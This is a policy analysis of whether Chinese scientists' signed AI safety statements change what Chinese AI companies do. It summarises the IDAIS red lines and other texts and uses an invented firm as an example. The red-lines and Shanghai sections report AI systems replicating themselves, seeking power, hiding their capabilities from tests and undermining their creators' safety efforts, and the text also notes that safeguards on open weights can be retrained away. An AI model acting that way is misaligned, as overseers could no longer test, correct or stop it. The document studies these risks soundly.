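# Do Chinese Scientists' AI Safety Statements Change What Chinese AI Companies Do?

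## The scientists, the developers and what counts as influence

Since October 2023, senior Chinese scientists have signed international statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The main series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western researchers agree on a joint text. Over the same period, Chinese companies have become major suppliers of powerful AI models to the rest of the world. The signatories want developers to check such models for catastrophic dangers and to prevent the worst of them. It is unclear whether the companies do anything differently as a result.

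In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed a statement from IDAIS. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed "red lines", things that no AI system should do, and put the onus on developers to show that their systems will not cross them. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company is preparing a new model for release. For Yao's signature to affect her work, somebody at the company has to hear of the statement and think that it calls for a response. That person also needs the authority to turn the response into an instruction, such as to run a certain test, leave out certain data or hold back the model until the results are in. The company then has to stick to the instruction even when it is under pressure to launch on time. If a regulator or a big customer had already demanded the same test, the signature made no difference,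 because the engineer would have run the test anyway.

The day after they agreed on the text, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Some executives therefore heard the scientists' views, but changing what their companies do is harder.

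### The scientists and the companies

Five scientists recur across the dialogues and the institutions around them. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts him among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risk. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Yao started the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All four signed the most recent declaration, in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts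 and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Xue Lan is a policy scholar, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Xue and Zeng both spoke in Washington in April 2026 at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 dialogue and trains its own models.

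Someone who signs an IDAIS statement endorses its text, but an adviser to a report may not. Yao and Zhang were also senior advisers to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser.

Frontier developers are organisations that train general-purpose models near the most capable in the world. China has six main ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family of more than 460 models, which anyone can download. Users downloaded them over 3 billion times in six months, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models and a video generator, Seedance. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan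 models.

The other three began as AI start-ups. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 surprised people worldwide in January 2025, and the company has since reached V4. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026) reported that the K3 version has 2.8 trillion parameters. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua and makes the GLM models. In August 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) put the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones, based on what Webster called the Silicon Valley consensus. The list of six will soon change. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big names from other parts of the tech industry that are now building large language models from scratch.

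Some of the scientists also work for the companies. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own page, lists Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng, its chief scientist Tang Jie (also a Tsinghua professor) and ByteDance's head of research Li Hang among the signatories.

### Frontier risks and open weights

The scientists address frontier risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

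Chinese companies already run safety assessments, which China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires, but Singer and colleagues describe these as aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. A company could run thousands of such checks without testing whether its model would help someone culture a pathogen. Mandarin also generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security", as Webster points out. A Chinese company's claim to take safety seriously may therefore have nothing to do with what Yao signed.

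How a company releases a model matters as much as what it tests. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models open source, though the developers usually keep the training data and code private.

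According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor and limit its use, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The person who has the copy can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai and at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that specialises in AI safety, warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even retraining with no harmful intent can weaken the safeguards.

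No one can undo the release of an open model, whereas a company can open a closed one at any time. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this does stop many casual users. But anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it.

Open release also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, outside researchers can inspect it, and speakers of small languages can adapt it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models need so much computing power that mostly well-funded groups could misuse them, and they see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. But scientists have to persuade a company before it publishes its weights, whereas a company that hosts its own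 model can still come to agree with them a month after launch and add safeguards then.

### Four levels of uptake

Company responses differ a great deal in strength, and it helps to keep four levels apart. The examples use an invented developer, Heron.

1. Public endorsement. Heron's chief executive signs a statement, or tells a conference that people must stay in control of AI.
2. Written framework. Heron publishes rules on which risks it tests for, what result counts as too dangerous and what it will do then. One rule: if biology students plan a hazardous experiment much better with the model than with a search engine, the weights stay in-house.
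3. Published test results. Heron brings out a model together with a system card, a document on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. According to the card, students with the model scored 34 per cent on the planning task and students with a search engine 31.
4. Changed training or release decision. Heron's next model lifts the students to 58 per cent. The company removes certain virology papers from the training data and trains again, or it keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers.

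At the third level, the engineer has at least run a test. The public gets a different model, or the same model on different terms, only at the fourth level.

Companies don't necessarily reach the levels in order. Heron could filter its training data for years without publishing anything about it, or publish a fine framework that nobody at the company applies. Some levels are also easier for outsiders to observe than others. An endorsement is public, while a cancelled release may leave no trace, so counting public documents will tend to make companies look better than they are at the first two levels and possibly worse at the fourth.

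### Five tests of cause

Suppose Heron did change something. The scientists influenced that change if the company would have acted differently or later without their statement. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so any answer rests on indirect evidence. This evidence comes from five tests: timing, wording, participation, comparison between firms, and other possible causes.

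Timing is the easiest to check. If Heron's engineers were already running the biology test in January, a statement from March did not prompt them to start. Dates are therefore good for ruling out influence, but they are nearly useless for showing it, because the dialogues happen so often. The scientists met in October 2023, March 2024, September 2024, July 2025 and shortly before June 2026, always less than eleven months apart, so anything a Chinese company has done about safety since late 2023 came within a year of an IDAIS statement.

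Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence if the wording is distinctive. A company that lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could have taken them from many sources, because they are standard headings in writing on frontier risk. The Beijing signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company that adopted that fraction would very probably have got it from these scientists or their circle.

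A signatory may also have drafted the company's framework, reviewed it, sat on an advisory board or simply worked there. A named role shows how the statement could have affected the company's practice, which the dates and the vocabulary cannot show. It doesn't establish whether the statement influenced the company or the company's plans led to the signature. Tang Jie and Li Hang had industry posts when they signed, and a company scientist may sign because the firm already intends to act.

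If signatories influence firms through personal contact, the firms close to them should change their practices earlier or more than firms without such contact. Z.ai, which originated at Tsinghua, is an obvious candidate for the first group. But there are only six main developers, so a single exception can reverse the result. Closeness to a university also correlates with other factors that could explain a difference, such as a company's age, size or interest in foreign customers. If both groups changed equally, that would count against personal influence, but the scientists might still have influenced all the firms at once through a regulator.

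The hardest problem is ruling out other causes, because regulation, foreign pressure and commercial interest can all push a company towards the conduct that the scientists asked for. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service and did not release the weights. Webster thinks business reasons are a more likely explanation than caution, since Alibaba has a huge cloud operation and wants customers on it, and with Qwen 3.8 the company went back to releasing the weights of its top models. Officials can also do what scientists want for their own reasons. Singer and colleagues judge that Beijing backed a national AI safety network, which several of these scientists helped to build, mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

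Regulation could also explain what companies do, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the statements because signatories like Xue also advise the government. A rule that forces companies to test their models may have changed their behavior while the statements mattered little, or the signatories may have influenced the companies through the rule. Telling these apart means asking the same questions about the rule: when officials began drafting it, whose words they used, and who took part in the discussions.

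The Heron example shows how the tests work together. In March a Tsinghua dean signs a statement on biological risk, and in July Heron publishes a framework with a biological threshold. The framework's risk categories match a draft national standard from May as closely as they match the statement. Heron's lawyers wrote the framework, and no signatory saw it. In August Plover, a second invented developer with no university ties, publishes nearly the same document. A foreign bank had told both companies in April that it would buy from neither without a written risk policy. The draft standard and the bank's demand fully explain Heron's framework, which a newspaper could have credited to the scientists. They also explain why two such different firms published in the same summer.

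Rough numbers, also invented, show that the dates were weak evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent chance that the statement influenced Heron. A company would publish a framework within the year 80 per cent of the time if the statement had influenced it, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, given what standards and customers demand anyway. When the framework appears, the odds of influence go up by a factor of 80/60, or about 1.3, which raises the observer's estimate from 20 to 25 per cent before the bank's role is considered.

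Now suppose the dates are the same, but there was no bank and no draft standard, and the framework contains an unusual threshold that otherwise appears only in a signatory's unpublished draft. If 30 per cent of influenced companies would copy that threshold and 2 per cent of the rest would arrive at it by chance, the odds of influence rise another fifteenfold, and the probability goes from 25 per cent to 83 per cent.

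## What Chinese scientists signed and what the texts ask of developers

Borrowed wording and personal participation count as evidence only if we know exactly what the scientists wrote and who signed it. The texts are five IDAIS statements, two editions of a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus, and the International AI Safety Report. Only the IDAIS statements consist mainly of requests, and most of those are addressed to governments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the Beijing text and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which the scientists signed in Venice, and its editors class both as applying primarily to government. Even without the requests to governments, the IDAIS statements contain plenty for companies to do.

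### Oxford, October 2023

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists 19 signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua, Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. The list shows no current company post for any of the four.

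The signatories' only direct request to leading developers was to commit at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) to safety. The Beijing signatories repeated the fraction five months later, so a company that adopted it could have taken it from either text.

Their other requests to developers involve a regulator. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers should show that their systems will not cross certain red lines, which the Oxford signatories did not define. Developers should also give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. The regulator could then compare the predictions with the results to see how well a company understands its own model.

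The Chinese version is stricter than the English on one point. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system is safe, whereas in Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licensing requirement.

The signatories wanted states to introduce compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits, monitoring of large data centres, and a way to shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. They explicitly included open-source copies in the registration scheme. A complete shutdown is close to impossible for open-weight models.

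### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024 the scientists wrote down what the red lines were. IDAIS published five and called the list non-exhaustive:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
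3. Weapons. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

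The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A model that could copy itself onto another server has crossed the replication line even if it has never done so, so a developer can test for this before release. The line on power seeking concerns a system's actions, and the signatories did not define "unduly". They also gave no number for "substantially" in the line on weapons. If Heron's model raised biology students' scores on a planning task from 31 to 58 per cent, the company could still argue that the model had not crossed that line.

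The tests for the other lines depend on the fifth, because a good result on replication or cyberattacks means very little if the model can hide what it is capable of.

Apart from the budget share, the signatories asked developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They asked states to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to align their rules internationally. Access to global markets would depend on whether a country's regulations had passed an international audit. Alibaba could then lose foreign customers because of gaps in Chinese law, however careful the company had been.

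Beijing also drew the most company signatures. In IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which sets out the signatories dialogue by dialogue, 13 of the 24 Beijing names are Chinese:

- Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Yang Yaodong of Peking University
- Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
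- Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI, and Edward Tian Suning, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo
- Fu Ying, a former diplomat, whom the organisers list without an affiliation

The four businesspeople almost certainly held those posts when they signed, though the biographies are weaker evidence of this than they look, because IDAIS seems to update them. The biography under the Oxford statement now lists Bengio as founder and scientific advisor of his institute in Montréal, whereas the 2023 announcement listed him as its scientific director. There is little doubt about Zhang Peng, who founded his company. The text does not commit any signatory's employer to anything.

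### Venice, September 2024

In Venice the scientists proposed a procedure for applying the red lines. An early-warning threshold would mark the capability level at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but if a model exceeds it, the developer would have to write a safety case before deployment, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Independent auditors would check these assurances, and monitoring would continue after release.

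The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and that this is not enough for the guarantee they asked for. A company can therefore publish a system card with many test scores and still fall far short of their request.

They wanted states to mandate the testing and audits, and to make sure auditors get enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before a company trains or deploys the model any further. Other requests, such as those for contingency plans for severe incidents and global funds for research on verifying developers' claims, concerned only governments and funders.

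Twelve signatories came from China, counting Zhang Ya-Qin, whom IDAIS marks as a Venice signatory on its main page but omits from the separate Venice list. The newcomers were He Tianxing of Tsinghua, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of Shanghai AI Lab, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. Tang was the only Chinese signatory with a listed company post. Zhang Peng and Li Hang did not sign this time, so the more demanding text had no signatory from ByteDance.

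### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai signatories were concerned about deception and about AI systems escaping human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that summer's World AI Conference, found that much of the content echoed earlier dialogues. Earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, but the Shanghai statement described systems that already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

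The first of the statement's three calls applies most directly to companies. It would require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and monitor them before and after deployment. The second call is for states to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. The third is for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't need to add safeguards afterwards. It would be hard to prove or disprove that a company had responded to the third call.

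Fifteen of the 32 signatories came from Chinese organisations. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu Ying, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao and Tian Tian signed again. The new names included Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that trains its own models, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who also signed, both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, and hold posts in the industry alliance that collects companies' safety pledges. The remaining four were Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong of Fudan University, and Fu Jie of Shanghai AI Lab.

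Zhou Bowen attended but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are. Afterwards the scientists presented the statement to senior officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies, whom the organisers did not name.

### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced the most urgent text and the most practical one. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives it in full in both languages. (AIR is Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, and the title is about preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society.)

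The signatories warned that, on current trends, terrorists, criminals and individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They also wrote that preparation had lagged so far that some damage was now likely.

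The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. In controlled studies, people wrote substantially better virology protocols with the systems' help than with the internet alone. By mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with some steps of the laboratory work itself. The signatories called current safeguards fragile, especially those on open-weight models.

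They asked developers and governments to agree on thresholds for cyberattack capability that trigger testing before deployment and a delay in release. They wanted the agreement to be a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. During the delay, they wanted developers to give early access to vetted defenders, who can repair the flaws the model finds. They also asked developers to check users' identities and watch for misuse of the models most capable of cyberattacks.

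On biology, the requests depend on how a company releases its models. The signatories asked developers of closed models to train their models harder to refuse dangerous requests, verify who gets access to the risky capabilities, and monitor use. They asked developers of open-weight models to filter high-consequence biological knowledge out of the training data. They thought filtering could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers develop something stronger, but did not regard it as a lasting solution by itself. They also asked developers to measure how well the filters work at production scale and to release the software.

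They added that only validated users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until wider defences mature. A company that publishes its models' weights would have to remove those capabilities first or withhold the weights.

Much of the rest consisted of requests to states, such as hardening power grids and hospitals, building national capacity to test models, and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders. The English and Chinese versions contain the same requests but give different figures for what is at stake. The figures are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in one version, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the other.

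The scientists had also changed their approach since Beijing. In 2024 they said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In London in 2026 they assumed that dangerous models exist and asked who should get to use them, without using the term "red line". A company that kept such a model behind identity checks might satisfy the London text while violating the Beijing one. The London requests are more useful for judging companies now because developers can act on them with the models they have.

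Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories and says many other researchers signed, without naming them, so any count of Chinese signatories for London is a minimum.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government convened more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 to agree on what safety researchers should work on. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, sorted the priorities into three areas:

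- Risk assessment: measuring how severe and how likely a harm is, and making it possible for outsiders to audit the result.
- Development: specifying how a system should behave, building it that way, and verifying that it does.
- Control: monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong.

These are requests for research, so a company cannot violate them. The contributors left AI policy out of scope, but they argued that rivals have an interest in sharing some results, such as risk thresholds, just as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety.

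Fifteen contributors came from Chinese organisations. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the eight-person planning committee. Six more came from Tsinghua, two each from Shanghai AI Lab, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, and one from BAAI. No one represented a Chinese company. The closest was Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman, who is listed as co-founder of WIZ.AI, a Singapore firm.

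By contrast, 11 people came from American developers: four from Google DeepMind (which is based in London but owned by Google), two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Some were senior. The participant list from the conference, SCAI (2025), gives Johannes Heidecke's role as head of safety systems at OpenAI. A discussion there could have directly changed how OpenAI tested its models, but someone would have had to pass the idea on to a Chinese company.

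This had changed a year later, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) listed five contributors from Chinese companies: Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of the payments company Ant Group, Xiao Yajun of Huawei and Tian Tian of RealAI. Six people from five American developers contributed. Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still had no contributors. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse were on the steering committee.

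The contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, so Alibaba has not endorsed the new edition. They describe it as "not a policy document", though parts of it come close to advice. They added society's resilience to AI misuse as a fourth area. For open-weight models, they gave priority to worst-case testing before release, in which the developer retrains its own model for harm to see what a malicious user could get out of it. They judged careful filtering of training data to be the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards, which agrees with the London request.

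### Roles in the International AI Safety Report

Contributors to this report hold four different roles, and none of them involves endorsing a policy. People still often cite Chinese participation in it as if it meant signing another statement.

Governments nominate the members of the expert advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. China's nominee was Zeng Yi, who is listed in both the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). China was again among the nominating countries for 2026. Panel members give technical feedback to the chair. According to the British government's notice on the panel, they are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. This is the only one of the roles that includes bringing the content back to China.

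Senior advisers are prominent researchers who review a consolidated draft. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin did this for the 2026 report. Writers draft the text, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the 2026 writing group. Outside organisations also send in comments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank 18 industry reviewers, none of them Chinese, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

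The writing team adopts feedback only where it thinks this is appropriate, so the report can include passages that reviewers or advisers objected to. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations for them to endorse.

### Where the Chinese names come from

The table counts people by the Chinese organisation listed for them in the documents, because nationality can't be inferred from a name. The state-backed institutes are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Tang Jie is counted under companies, although he is also a professor. The "other" category consists of Fu Ying and Concordia AI staff.

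| Text | Universities | State-backed institutes | Companies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Venice 2024 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| London 2026 (named only) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
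| International AI Safety Report (named only) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Different people in all | 14 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 47 |

Ten of the 47 held company positions, and six of those ten signed an IDAIS statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, was the only employee of an American frontier developer to sign any of the first four. Chinese companies were therefore better represented among people who signed demands, though American companies had the larger presence where researchers compared methods.

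Only five of the ten worked for one of China's six main developers: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie at Zhipu, Li Hang and Sunny Yuqing Sun at ByteDance, and Liu Dapeng at Alibaba. Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear. The lists give people's main posts and leave out directorships and shareholdings, so they may understate the ties between the academics and the companies. But they do show that China's leading developers did not collectively sign up to these requests.

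### Requests that outsiders can check

Some requests are too vague to hold a company to. Nobody can say whether a model has increased its influence "unduly", or how much effort on safe-by-design systems would be enough. Other requests are precise, but the public may never know whether a company has met them, such as the Oxford signatories' request that companies give their risk assessments to a ministry.

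The requests below are specific enough to compare with what a company does. The request on biological data is unusually easy to check, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it with biology questions. The request on spending is the most exact but probably the hardest to check, because the company would have to publish its budget.

| Request to developers | Dialogue | Evidence to look for |
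|---|---|---|
| Spend at least a third of AI R&D on safety | Oxford, Beijing | Published R&D spending with the safety share shown separately |
| Show before release that a model will not cross the red lines | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Results from before the release date on self-replication, weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
| Write a safety case for any model above an early-warning threshold | Venice | A published threshold, and a safety case that refers to it |
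| Submit safety claims to independent audit | Venice | A named auditor and an account of what it had access to |
| Red-team models, and monitor them after release | Shanghai | Red-teaming results, incident reports, blocked accounts |
| Delay wider release of models above a cyber threshold, and let defenders in first | London | A staged release, with the company's reasons and the early users |
| Verify the identity of people who use the models most capable of cyberattacks | London | The checks that a new customer meets when signing up |
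| Filter high-consequence biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models | London | A description of the filter, released code, and low scores when outsiders test the weights |

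## Why Singapore, Britain and Canada convene Chinese scientists, and what they gain

Somebody had to invite the scientists, find a venue and arrange for a first draft of each of these texts. Singapore and Britain have done much of this work, and Canada has contributed mainly through Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montréal. All three countries are middle powers, meaning states that are less powerful than the United States or China but can still shape international outcomes. Their governments cannot order a Chinese company to test a model or hold back its weights, and convening scientists is one of the few ways they can affect how Chinese companies build AI.

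### How a host gains influence

A host exerts influence through ordinary decisions, starting with the guest list. Suppose one seat is left. If the host gives it to a Tsinghua dean, Heron's engineers won't hear about biological thresholds unless the dean tells someone at the company. If Heron's head of testing gets it instead, she can change a test the following week, but the final document loses a famous name that ministers would have noticed. The host also decides who writes the draft, which matters because guests mostly argue about what is already in it. Afterwards, the host can choose who hears the result, put parts of it into its own rules, or invite everyone back a year later and ask what they did.

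The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government's digital agency, organised the country's 2025 conference with support from the digital ministry, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI* (2025). The organisers planned for 50 people, and more than twice as many came. The timing helped, because a large machine-learning conference was bringing some 8,500 participants to the city, as the digital minister, Josephine Teo, noted when she opened Singapore's event. As planners, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin could influence the event from the start.

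*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as its starting points the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen research agendas, which the drafters combined and revised over several rounds of comments. Some agendas came from individual researchers. The organisations on the list are all British or American, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese company that uses the Consensus's vocabulary could therefore have taken it directly from an American competitor.

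The intended audience was mostly officials. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Teo complained that important research often fails to reach policy discussions, and hoped the results would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later. Singapore could also reach Beijing directly, since AI safety and governance had been a focus of its digital policy dialogue with China in 2024.

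Singapore invited people back for a second exchange in May 2026. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. Bengio and colleagues name Concordia AI's Oskar Galeev as one of three lead writers, so a Beijing organisation helped write the text this time. Galeev had also worked with Z.ai staff on a risk framework for open-weight models, which gave Singapore an indirect link to that company.

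On the first day of that exchange, Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Asia. The scheme applies to testing firms, so it would affect a Chinese developer only if customers began asking for accredited tests. Still, a government can follow a conference with a scheme like this, which a group of professors cannot do.

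### What Singapore wants

In a panel discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Teo explained the policy by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it could not run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain aircraft. She thinks the same holds for AI. Singapore wants its region to adopt AI widely, and much of the technology will come from abroad. If Singaporean firms run Alibaba's Qwen, their government has a practical reason to care about Alibaba's safety testing.

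Singapore also has a diplomatic motive. Teo (2026) pointed out in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* that Singapore has six million people and that more than 30 years ago it became convener of the UN's Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members. Hosting gives a small country a part in discussions that it could not otherwise expect to shape.

Singapore also filled a gap between global summits. The Paris AI summit ended in disagreement in February 2025, with the United States and Britain refusing to sign the declaration, and the next global summit was a year away. Singapore held its conference that April, as Euronews (2025) reported.

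Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA staff, argues that the Consensus gives ASEAN members a common language and helps keep local systems in line with international practice. If the region adopts that language, Singapore will have had a large part in choosing it.

### Britain and Canada

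Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was the first of the large government meetings. Britain invited China, which signed the summit's declaration along with the United States. Unlike Singapore's first exchange, the summit included two of China's six main developers, Alibaba and Tencent, according to the British government's published list of attendees.

The International AI Safety Report also came out of that summit. Bengio chairs the report, which lists its secretariat as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This work has kept Britain involved even though other countries have hosted the summits since. The institute deals with nominees from many governments, including China's, though it doesn't control the report's conclusions.

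Britain's interest lies partly in the institute's reputation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain's asset is its technical credibility, because safety depends on what a model does, not where it was built. It also advises Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models, since British start-ups depend on cheap open weights. A government that takes this advice has reason to keep talking to Chinese developers, both to test their models and because its companies want to use them.

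The London dialogue of April 2026, by contrast, was part of the scientists' own series and had a co-host in Oxford. A meeting held in Britain is not necessarily convened by the British government, and only the government could, for example, offer a Chinese company access to state testers.

Canada contributes mainly people. Bengio chairs the safety report, helped start the dialogues and sits on the Singapore steering committee with Tegan Maharaj, who is also at Mila. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text, was Bengio's scientific adviser on the safety report through Mila. The 2026 Singapore text lists officials from Singapore, India, Britain, South Korea, Japan and the EU as contributors, but none from Canada. Montréal gains standing as a research centre, but it is hard to identify what the Canadian government gains. Canada's role would probably shrink a good deal if Bengio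 stopped taking part.

### Charities and universities as hosts

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, an unofficial exchange between experts who do not negotiate for their governments. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises it. Andrew Yao, one of the leading signatories, helped to host the 2025 meeting in Shanghai as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the Forum's partners for the event.

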